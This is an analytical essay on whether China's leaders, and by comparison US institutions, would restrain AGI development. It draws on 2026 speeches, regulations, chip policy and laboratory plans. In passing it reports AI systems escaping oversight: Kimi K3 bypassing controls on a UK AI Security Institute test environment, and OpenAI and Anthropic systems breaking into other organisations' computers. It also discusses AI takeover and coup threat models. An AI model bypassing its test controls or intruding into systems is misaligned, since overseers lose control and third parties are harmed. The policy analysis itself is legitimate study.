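Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026 he published a long article in China Cyberspace, a magazine managed by the internet regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* summarized the article as saying that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control". Someone who already believed the restraint argument could easily have taken this as confirmation from one of the best-informed men in China.

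Chen himself wrote that adversaries who misused AI could "directly threaten" the security of China's political system, institutions and ideology, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He was referring to "hostile forces" who use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society, and to foreign spies who use AI to collect secrets. He also warned that AI was getting better at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to Chinese infrastructure.

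The sources also express fear for social order, mostly as something that enemies would exploit. In Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), a translation with commentary, the passage on the Party's governing position concerns networks that produce persuasive, human-sounding text at industrial scale. Those networks would threaten the Party by doing what their operators wanted. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke observes that Chen does not mention human extinction. She ranks influence operations and social instability as his top concern, followed by cyberthreats.

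Chen is at least as clear about wanting more AI. He calls it the main arena of global technological competition and says the state must treat it as a strategic industry. He wants China to rely on itself, mobilise resources across the whole nation and achieve a "systemic leap" in its AI capabilities, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. Many of these phrases come from Xi. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) notes this about the parts that reuse the Shanghai speech. We can therefore learn little from them about Chen's private opinions, but his readers can learn what the leadership expects of them. The minister is not preparing officials to give up AI, since he tells them to make the country's AI much stronger even in an article about its dangers.

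We would expect this from the worked example. If the main danger is AI in enemy hands, China needs better AI to detect the deepfakes, find the flaws first and replace the American products. Reports that a minister thinks AI threatens Party rule could therefore be evidence that China will develop AI faster.

An American official nevertheless told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks. This deserves some weight, because the official may have seen intelligence that the public has not. But the newspaper's account does not make clear whether the official was confirming the article as Chen wrote it or as the newspaper described it. If the official meant Chen's own text, then Beijing worries in private about hostile use, much as it does in public. If the official meant the newspaper's version, the remark suggests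 a private fear of runaway AI that Chen left out, which would be much more important. The official was also anonymous and belonged to an administration divided over whether to negotiate with China, and someone on either side might have had reasons to describe Beijing's mood in a particular way.

Chen's silence about an AI that seizes power for itself proves little, because the Party may not want its spy chief to speculate in print about something that could replace the Party.

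### Xi at the White House

On 24 September, standing beside Donald Trump, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* quotes a US official who thought the remark reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

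Xi had now repeated the phrase to a foreign leader, in a setting where every word is planned, so its use in July was deliberate. He still did not propose to slow down. He told the Americans that competition between the two countries should be healthy, "a race of catching up with one another", and a government that planned to drop out of the race would be unlikely to describe it that way. Before the meeting, Trump had announced that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. In these remarks, neither man named a system that his country would not build.

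### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

In mid-November, a few days before Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

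The *Qiushi* article describes a danger from AI itself, with no hostile foreigner involved. Official Chinese sources had raised the idea before. The regulator's framework had described a leap in intelligence, and the commentary on its website had mentioned human survival. But now the Party's own theory journal had printed it. *Qiushi* is required reading for ambitious officials, so the article makes it harder to claim that Beijing raises this fear only when foreigners are listening.

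There are good reasons to read the article cautiously. Some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a change in policy. The translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI that rapidly improves itself. The article does not call for slower development, and since it appeared just before a summit, it might have been meant partly for Americans. One way to judge its authority is to see whether Xi or the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, uses the same language.

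| Text | Whose words | Fear that stands out | What the authors ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, September 2024 | Specialists under the regulator | AI escaping control, as a future possibility | Awareness of the risk |
| Framework, September 2025 | The regulator | AI escaping control after a sudden leap | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Xi | Loss of human control, in general terms | Human control, open innovation, fewer security barriers |
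| China Cyberspace, 13 September 2026 | A minister | Enemies using AI | Stronger security and a "systemic leap" in capability |
| White House, 24 September 2026 | Xi | Loss of human control, in general terms | Human control and healthy competition |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | The Party's theory journal | AI escaping control and threatening survival | No slowdown |

The people who describe an AI escaping control most explicitly could not stop a state-led project on their own authority. Xi could, but he uses the mildest words. This may be a matter of style, since heads of government everywhere tend to speak in generalities, but it means his statements offer little evidence that he would restrain such a project.

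### Are cautious words cheap?

A sceptic would say that none of these statements matters, because a state that is behind loses nothing by recommending caution. The gap closes if the leading state listens, and otherwise the trailing state still looks responsible and carries on as before.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China's leaders would restrain their own AGI project. Suppose also that leaders who would restrain it call for human control 90 per cent of the time, and that leaders who would not, but who are behind, do so 75 per cent of the time because it is good publicity. Hearing the call would then justify raising the estimate to only 23 per cent (0.18 / 0.78). If China were ahead, unrestrained leaders might make the call only 30 per cent of the time, since rivals could hold them to their words, and hearing it would raise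 the estimate to 43 per cent.

Analysts can also easily count the same evidence several times. One who treated the six texts in the table as independent and equally informative would raise their estimate from 20 to 43 per cent, even though a state merely trying to look responsible would have said the same things. Chen borrowed from Xi, and Xi repeated himself, so the true figure should be well below 43 per cent.

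China seems to think it is behind. Yang's article, written for a domestic audience, admits that China still depends on foreigners for high-end training chips and is often in the awkward position of a "chaser". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Beijing looks more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind its American competitors. Talk of caution may also benefit China. Its diplomats argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances. They can make this argument because China publicly emphasises using AI across its economy over frontier research, and calls for human control fit it well. Xi has also paired such calls with complaints about security restrictions.

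But being behind doesn't fully explain China's cautious wording, which one would expect to soften as China caught up. DeepSeek's R1 brought a Chinese developer to the frontier in early 2025, yet the framework published that September was more alarmed than the one before it. Chan's other explanation for the more recent statements is that Chinese officials have been watching accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in very closely. The accidents came while Beijing was growing more worried about its position, so it is hard to tell which had more effect.

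The domestic texts are better evidence that the fear is genuine, because a government has less reason to mislead its own officials. They also show that the fear has had limited effect. Zhong takes loss of control seriously but rejects any refusal to develop AI. Yang responds to China's weakness by urging it to find its own way to take the lead. Even if all the speeches to foreign audiences were propaganda, the domestic texts would still indicate that some Party writers are worried and want to keep going.

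Beijing also doesn't act as if it wants Americans to rely on its restraint. On 23 November the New York Times published an opinion article predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so Americans who feared losing the lead should simply wait. A government using cautious words to slow its rival would have been glad to let this prediction stand. Instead, Global Times compared the article to fiction in *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* and boasted of the "fast, steady pace" of Chinese progress. The tabloid's editors care about national pride and may not have consulted any diplomat, but their reply makes a coordinated deception somewhat less likely. The reply also doesn't support the case that China will hold back.

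Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, accepts that the Party would not welcome an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he thinks it would be "a huge leap" to infer that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially when it believes it is at a disadvantage. China loses nothing by talking about limits, but it could lose a great deal from an actual limit, since a freeze would leave it in second place.

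Statements that hurt somebody in China would therefore be more convincing. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the controls on a testing environment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A Chinese minister who publicly blamed Moonshot for this, as Zhong blamed the Americans for the Hugging Face affair, would embarrass a national champion. A minister who told officials that some systems were too dangerous for China to build, whatever the Americans did, would be giving up much more. If restrained leaders would make this second statement 40 per cent of the time and unrestrained leaders 4 per cent, an analyst who put the chance that China's leaders are restrained at 20 per cent should raise it to about 71 per cent after hearing the statement once.

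## Reading what the Chinese state and its companies do

A government's actions are better evidence than its speeches, because the government gives something up when it closes a project or turns away a shipment of chips. But the observer has to decide beforehand which actions to expect under each policy.

A state that refused AGI would cap the computing power or the abilities of new models and close projects that went past the cap, including its own. A state that wanted obedient AGI would test models for loyalty and keep building. A state racing to build AGI would move chips, money and its best researchers into a central project, and would probably stop publishing results. A state whose leaders didn't expect AGI soon would treat AI as one promising industry among several, with neither a cap nor a crash programme, and foreigners could easily mistake its lack of interest for fear.

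### Rules for chatbots

China's most detailed AI rules concern what chatbots tell the public. A national standard took effect in November 2025, and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of it by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Developers must sample each source of training data and drop any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must also write at least 2,000 test questions that could provoke bad answers, covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The first risk listed is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system.

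Officials want a chatbot that talks about the Party correctly, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. Developers need at least 500 questions that the model must decline and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs.

The standard's requirements and list of risks include no limit on a developer's computing power or a model's capability. A model that could copy itself onto other servers might pass if its answers were acceptable. The standard also allows one bad answer in ten, which is workable for a chatbot but would be absurd for a system that might seize power. Developers do have to inspect models regularly for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has planted, and this would interest a ruler who feared secret loyalties. But the standard, like the licensing review,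 covers only services for the public.

A limit on capability could exist in another rule or in an unpublished order. The Emerging Technology Observatory's digest *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists one public candidate, a draft regulation that would require ethics reviews for AI technology that could endanger humans or sway public opinion. Reviewers who could reject a project might slow research, but case-by-case review is much weaker than a cap on capability.

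Officials also seem wary of regulating AI too heavily. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report, describes a three-month campaign in which the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content. But people familiar with the government's thinking told the newspaper that Beijing feared too much regulation would leave China in the second tier of AI. CSET's translators doubt that the state can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. This evidence is consistent with a state that wants obedient AI but will accept imperfect obedience.

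### AI Plus and the whole-of-nation call

The government's main AI programme, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals, offices and public services. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* describes large-scale adoption as the main difference between China's approach and those of Europe and the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke noted in The Wire China in 2025 that Beijing pushed adoption harder after Chinese models had caught up with Western ones, when a state racing to build AGI might instead have put the money into a single project.

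A leadership that had accepted Tegmark's case for controllable "tool AI" might run the same programme, but it would hardly want its companies to develop stronger general models too. Beijing does want that. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang asked for technological innovation and industrial growth as well as adoption. Adoption also gives companies revenue and experience they can use to build the next model.

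In January 2026 Xi appeared to ask for something closer to a race. According to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), citing a South China Morning Post report, he urged officials to take a "whole-of-nation" approach to the bottlenecks in China's technology industry. The phrase recalls the campaign that gave China its nuclear weapons and first satellite. But Xi also told officials not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once". He was concerned about waste because local governments had paid for data centres that then stood idle.

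Ten days later he addressed the Politburo on future industries. He again wanted to use the state's power to mobilise, but he also wanted companies to lead and innovation resources to be concentrated in them, according to CSIS's translation of the official summary, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). A central AGI project would move resources away from companies. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 plan list embodied AI (AI that acts through robots and other machines) alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G (China Daily, 2026). Leaders who expected AGI to decide the contest with the United States would probably not have listed AI as one technology among several.

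### Wuhan

China has at least one state-backed project whose declared aim is AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two efforts in Wuhan. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced that they would build a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI" while bringing AI into the city's industry. In November 2022 Peking University's new institute in the same zone set out to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which software agents stand in for people. By 2025 a researcher on the project was describing a simulated population of millions that would show the long-term effects of different policies. The project's chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also wants the simulator to give officials early warning and help them monitor the movement of people.

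The Wuhan teams doubt that a model can reach AGI by reading text. They want it to learn as people do, by acting in a real or simulated environment. They also build values into the system from the start, both to give it a reason to explore and to keep what it learns and produces acceptable to the Party. They hope the system will end up with goals the Party approves of, whereas a censor can only check a chatbot's answers. If they succeeded, a ruler would have much less to fear from AGI.

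Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project across the country if it does well, because Chinese programmes usually start with a local trial. They take the project as evidence of a national AGI goal. It is strong evidence against an outright refusal to pursue AGI, and China's main science funding body supports this line of research. But research institutes seeking money have reason to describe their work in grand terms. The Chinese phrase for "autonomously controllable" also usually refers to independence from foreign suppliers, so it may have nothing to do with keeping an AI under control.

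Wuhan is weaker evidence of a race. The developers present their work at public forums, and the computing power is modest. The city's AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops in September 2024. That is roughly what 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at the precision commonly used for training, if the centre counts the same way. By then, American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips.

### The chips in Hong Kong

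China's chip policy is a better test than its slogans because Beijing had to decide in 2026 how many advanced foreign chips to accept. After trade talks, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 isn't Nvidia's newest chip, but Chinese companies have nothing as good for training. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as the H100, a chip similar to the H200 but with less memory bandwidth.

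Officials first told some companies that they could buy H200s only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). In July they prepared to let the largest companies have some, and Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) puts the ration at fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested. Deliveries started in August, but CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several big companies had received only about 10,000 each by the autumn, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong. The chips in Hong Kong would fill six clusters of 100,000. Sellers on the unofficial market were asking about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight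 H200s.

Beijing probably held back the chips because it did not want to depend on the United States. Turning away good training chips slows China's own laboratories, but the terms of the July ration suggest that this was not the aim. Companies could use the H200s only for training, and had to run their finished models on Chinese chips. A government afraid of stronger models would do the opposite, because training is what makes a model more capable. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports analysts' view that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it kept working towards self-sufficiency. Xi had stressed domestic chips and software in April 2025, at the first Politburo session on AI since 2018, according to a summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

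The stockpile is also evidence against a race. Leaders who expected AGI within two years, and thought that whoever built it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, would probably take all 600,000 chips and worry about dependence later. Most of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and Beijing has not explained its reasons, so its motive can only be inferred.

The government has been just as protective of companies. In April 2026 it blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a developer of AI agents, and ordered the deal cancelled, according to ETO. A state that wanted less work on agents at home might have allowed the sale. Limits on researchers' travel would be harder to interpret, because they keep knowledge in the country whether the state means to build AGI or to prevent it. Outsiders could learn much more from an order to halt a training run, but no such order has become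 public.

### What laboratory heads are planning

At least one leading Chinese laboratory is now working towards recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI (Z.ai), wrote to his employees about a "Touch High" plan that puts AGI research ahead of short-term revenue. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agent systems, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Tang wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure", according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the company will concentrate for two years on AI systems that can improve themselves.

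Tang may have expected the letter to leak, and ambition helps a company recruit, but he also committed money to that ambition. The safety work includes billions of dollars for understanding how AI systems reach their decisions. If that research went well, the Party could use it to check whether a system was loyal. As in the worked example, better control would make a fearful ruler more willing to build.

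Officials have encouraged such ambitions in at least one dangerous area. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, the Chinese government reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, Mint reports. Zhipu claimed in August that it had done so. This episode is probably the best guide to how the government responds when a rival acquires a frightening capability.

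Some engineers at Chinese labs told the Journal that an existential threat seemed distant because they were still months or more behind the Americans. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American labs may see more dangerous things. If she is right, Chinese developers could become more worried as they catch up, though by then they would have less time to act.

In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, senior Chinese researchers name chips, a weak business market and a shortage of people willing to bet on entirely new methods as obstacles to their work. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) recalled that rich Americans backed early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and thought rich Chinese would have preferred something safe. No one in either discussion complained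 of a political limit on capability, but they would be unlikely to do so in public.

### ChinaTalk's debate, eighteen months later

*An anon asks the question*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2025, presents an argument between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doesn't. The Believer first cites the Politburo, which stressed developing "artificial general intelligence" in spring 2023. The Skeptic replies that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and that the People's Daily soon explained it that way. An industry ministry programme that used the term aimed for data centres with just 1,024 processors and grouped AGI with the metaverse. The Believer points out that DeepSeek's founder had met Xi and the premier. The Skeptic replies that hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's later plans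 were still about applications.

They also disagree about money. The Bank of China had promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. That is $28 billion a year for everything from chips to robotics, while planned spending on Stargate, an American data-centre project, was $100 billion a year. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

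The Believer says that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if export controls did not stop them. The Skeptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, underused data centres because no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to bring them together.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke agreed, writing in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent and that the real race was between American companies. Several of the claims now seem dated.

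| Claim in April 2025 | Who made it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders do not have AGI in mind | Skeptic | Weaker: official texts now discuss a sudden leap in intelligence, but no leader has announced an AGI target |
| There is no central AGI project | Skeptic | Still holds, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Chinese start-ups are too poor to compete | Skeptic | Weaker: most were worth $3.3 billion or less, and Zhipu now plans to spend billions on safety research |
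| Nobody believes in AGI enough to buy chips on a large scale | Skeptic | Doubtful for companies, which want far more chips than Beijing lets in |
| Laboratory heads are aiming for AGI | Believer | Stronger: Zhipu is working on self-improving systems |
| China would build huge clusters if it had the chips | Believer | Untested, because most of the available H200s are still in Hong Kong |

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with American rules, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to CNA. They may want most of these to run existing products, so the orders are weak evidence of belief in AGI.

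ChinaTalk named two developments that could change its verdict: a radical centralisation of resources and a change in tone. Only the tone has changed. The newsletter also objected to treating China as a single actor, and this objection matters more now that Zhipu behaves as the Believer expected while the state mostly behaves as the Skeptic expected. A rival who asks only whether "China" is racing will miss the possibility that a private laboratory reaches AGI before the leadership has decided what it wants.

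### Unwilling or unable

A chip shortage and political restraint can produce the same slow progress. To see why, suppose that a project moves at the lower of two speeds, the one its chips allow and the one its leaders permit:

pace = min(capacity, permission).

An outsider who sees a project moving at a pace of 10 can't tell from its pace alone whether chips or leaders are limiting it. The chips might allow only 10 while the leaders would permit 50, or the chips might allow 50 while the leaders permit only 10. If the supply of chips doubled, the first project would speed up to 20 and the second would stay at 10.

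Chinese laboratories look more like the first project. A company short of chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek matched leading American models with about one-eleventh of the computing power. A company ordered to stay below a certain level would have less reason to do so, though it might still want to save money.

The chips in Hong Kong complicate this, because part of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. The government is unwilling to import them on a large scale, but it may still be willing to build AGI. Its reluctance should disappear once Chinese chips are good enough, and a rival who had mistaken that reluctance for fear of AGI would be surprised.

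Several observations would help to tell fear from shortage.

| What to watch | If leaders fear AGI | If chips are the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chips become plentiful, through imports or better Chinese ones | The largest training runs stay about the same size | The largest training runs grow quickly |
| Officials ration scarce chips | They restrict training first | They reserve the best chips for training, as in July 2026 |
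| Chinese companies get large data centres abroad | Beijing limits what they train there | Companies train their biggest models there |
| A laboratory gets close to self-improving AI | Officials stop it, and stop state laboratories too | Officials fund it or take it over |
| Regulators write new rules | They cap computing power or ability, even for unreleased models | They add more tests of content and loyalty |

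Tighter control over companies would not be enough to show that China's leaders fear AGI. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which Beijing reasserts ideological control when it feels strong and loosens it when it needs growth. If this pattern holds, improvements in both Chinese chips and the economy would lead to another crackdown on AI companies, whatever the leadership thought about AGI. How Beijing treats the state's own laboratories would be better evidence of whether it fears AGI.

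A secret central project would be harder to recognise. Leading researchers might stop publishing, and companies might stop releasing models that outsiders can download, but the same could happen if the state had shut the work down. Purchases of chips and electricity would help distinguish the two cases, since a secret project needs a lot of both.

### Could the Party stop a laboratory in time?

China's leadership has powerful means of stopping a company. It controls chip imports, it cancelled the Manus deal, and it halted Ant's share offering at the last moment. But the date of that offering was public, whereas a laboratory can start a dangerous training run without telling anybody. The chatbot licence can't prevent such a run, because developers apply for it after training the model.

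Officials would have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and enforce the decision before the system was beyond their control. Suppose the laboratory takes a month to report a warning sign, ministries argue for two months, and closing the project takes two weeks. That total of three and a half months is fast enough if the point of no return comes a year after the warning sign, but too slow if self-improvement shortens the interval to two months, even if everyone obeys. For comparison, Baidu waited about five months for permission to release ERNIE Bot, a chatbot. Officials would move faster in an emergency, but only after someone had recognised it.

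Noticing a problem is probably the hardest part. The public standard trains inspectors to look for forbidden answers, and a local government that has invested in a laboratory has little reason to report it. According to Slashdot, the authorities have added AI to their National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Such a plan is useful after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for an uncontrollable AGI.

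Some of the computing power is also abroad. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States has licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each company, and that most of the chips must stay outside the mainland. The Party could still order a company's managers to shut down a data centre abroad, but its officials could not go in and shut it down themselves. If the company had published the model for anyone to download, as Chinese developers often do with the government's encouragement, nobody could recall the copies.

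The Party could save time by putting officials in the laboratory before anything went wrong, as Beria did with the Soviet physicists. That would make the laboratory close to a state-led project, and the officials' superiors would soon want results from it.

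## Applying the same test to the United States and other governments

Elected leaders also want to keep power. If fear of losing power could stop Xi Jinping from building AGI, the same fear might stop an American president. But a president serves a fixed term, shares power with people he cannot dismiss, and does not own the laboratories that are closest to AGI.

### What a president stands to lose

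Under the US Constitution a president can win only two elections, and Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Suppose that once AGI exists, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it or its operators will displace the government. A ruler who expects to stay for another 20 years would have about a 64 per cent chance of losing power this way (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with about 10 per cent for a president with two years left. If both care only about their own time in office, the president has far less reason to restrain an AGI project. He may also restrain it out of concern for his party, his reputation or the constitution, but those motives are different from fear for his own position.

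Like the autocrats discussed earlier, a president might even gain from an AGI that replaced people who can refuse his orders. Few presidents may want to stay in office beyond a second term, but one who did would have an incentive to build AGI. He would have almost no lawful way to stay, so he would risk little by gambling on a system that might help him.

An AGI that obeyed the president would still threaten Congress, the courts and his successors. They are in the same position as the minister who opposed AGI in the earlier example, except that a president cannot dismiss a senator or a judge. The restraint argument's second premise, that AGI endangers a leader's hold on power, can therefore be true for most American officeholders but false for the president.

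### Who could stop him, or the company

A president who wanted control of AGI would have to take it from a company. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress, and he returned the mills. A president who seized an AI laboratory might also lose in court. But the Court ruled against Truman only after the seizure, and its ruling worked because he obeyed it.

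Congress became a stronger check on Trump in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses. They can now investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They can also question AI companies. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

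Passing a law to stop a company is much harder. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. On those figures, even if every Democrat agreed, they would be four votes short of ending a filibuster and would need 11 more senators and 29 more representatives to override a veto. Democrats also disagree about what to pass, with proposals ranging from technical standards to federal charters for AI companies.

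Divided power therefore makes it harder for a president to take over an AGI project, but also harder for anyone to stop one. The difficulty of stopping one may matter more, because American companies have already started AGI projects.

Voters can slow the companies without federal action. Hashim reports that more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed in November, and that Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. Many of these voters were probably more worried about electricity bills than about superintelligence. A foreign analyst who saw American construction slow could easily mistake this for caution in the White House.

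### Would an American superintelligence endanger democracy?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a successful American project would endanger the democracy it was supposed to defend. They start from the assumption, shared by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage. They point out that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have a similar advantage over the rest of the country. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

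Making the system obedient would not solve this problem, because the danger comes from the people it obeys. We want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would likewise have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out those principles and building them in would take time and public scrutiny, but a race would push the government to work quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any design would be enough, because republican government depends on keeping every source of power within bounds, and superintelligence may be too powerful to bound. In that case, they write, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

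The argument needs more support for its step from foreign to domestic power. The United States already has the world's strongest armed forces, but a president who ordered them to arrest Congress would need thousands of people to cooperate. Military superiority over China becomes power over Americans only if the AI system can replace or coerce those people, as in the AI-enabled coups discussed earlier. The argument is therefore stronger for a superintelligence that acts on its own than for one that designs weapons for soldiers to use.

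It also assumes that one group would be well ahead of everyone else in the country. If several companies had comparable systems, each could help resist a rival's attempt to seize power. A government in a hurry might remove this protection by merging the companies. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A single secret project of that kind would create the conditions that worry Katzke and Futerman.

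People who favour an American project argue that the country's institutions would restrain it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, stresses that the founders divided authority among three branches so each would constrain the others. Katzke and Futerman quote both. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they question whether it would.

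Events in 2026 give the reply some support. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers, newspapers investigated, and members of Congress used the incidents to argue for new laws. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a ban on superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An engineer at a Chinese state laboratory who publicly endorsed such a ban would take a much greater personal risk. Free speech and a free press therefore give a democracy a better chance of noticing danger in time, which is the third premise.

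But these checks worked on companies that disclosed their accidents and on systems that could not overpower a government. Reporters and most legislators would know little about a classified project, and judges can rule only on disputes that someone brings to them. Once a president controlled a superintelligence, a court order would restrain him only if he chose to obey it. Democratic institutions are therefore much more able to prevent a dangerous project than to restrain one that has already succeeded.

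### What American leaders did in 2026

Trump's administration became more cautious in one respect. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Los Angeles Times reports that the latest models "spooked" parts of the administration, which then came to support a loose federal framework for releasing them.

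Trump rejected guardrails in September. He called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection anyone needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A leader who feared that AI might replace him would be unlikely to offer himself as the safeguard against it. He seems to have pressed ahead for the sake of economic growth and competition with China, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026).

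Trump may not have had the same danger in mind as his critics. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He also said that officials would write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know "superintelligence" had a technical meaning. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet that opposes Trump, but his explanation supports its reading, as does his earlier remark about leaving superintelligence "exactly where it is". If he uses the word to mean AI in general, his enthusiasm is weak evidence of whether he would build a system that could displace him.

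On 29 September Trump made the new term official in an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence". The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control: each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor and puts a board committee in charge. The companies also promise to keep their models from breaking into other people's systems.

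That last promise shows concern about loss of control, which is understandable after the summer's break-ins. But the accord gives little sign that Trump feared the companies as rivals to the state. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump let the companies choose their own auditors, who report to company boards, whereas Stalin put secret policemen in his nuclear plants.

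The Super Intelligence Force that Trump created on 4 October is closer to what a worried ruler might want. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, and he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Clayton had earlier said of AI that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it". A president who feared that someone else might control a superintelligence could well choose an intelligence chief to watch AI companies.

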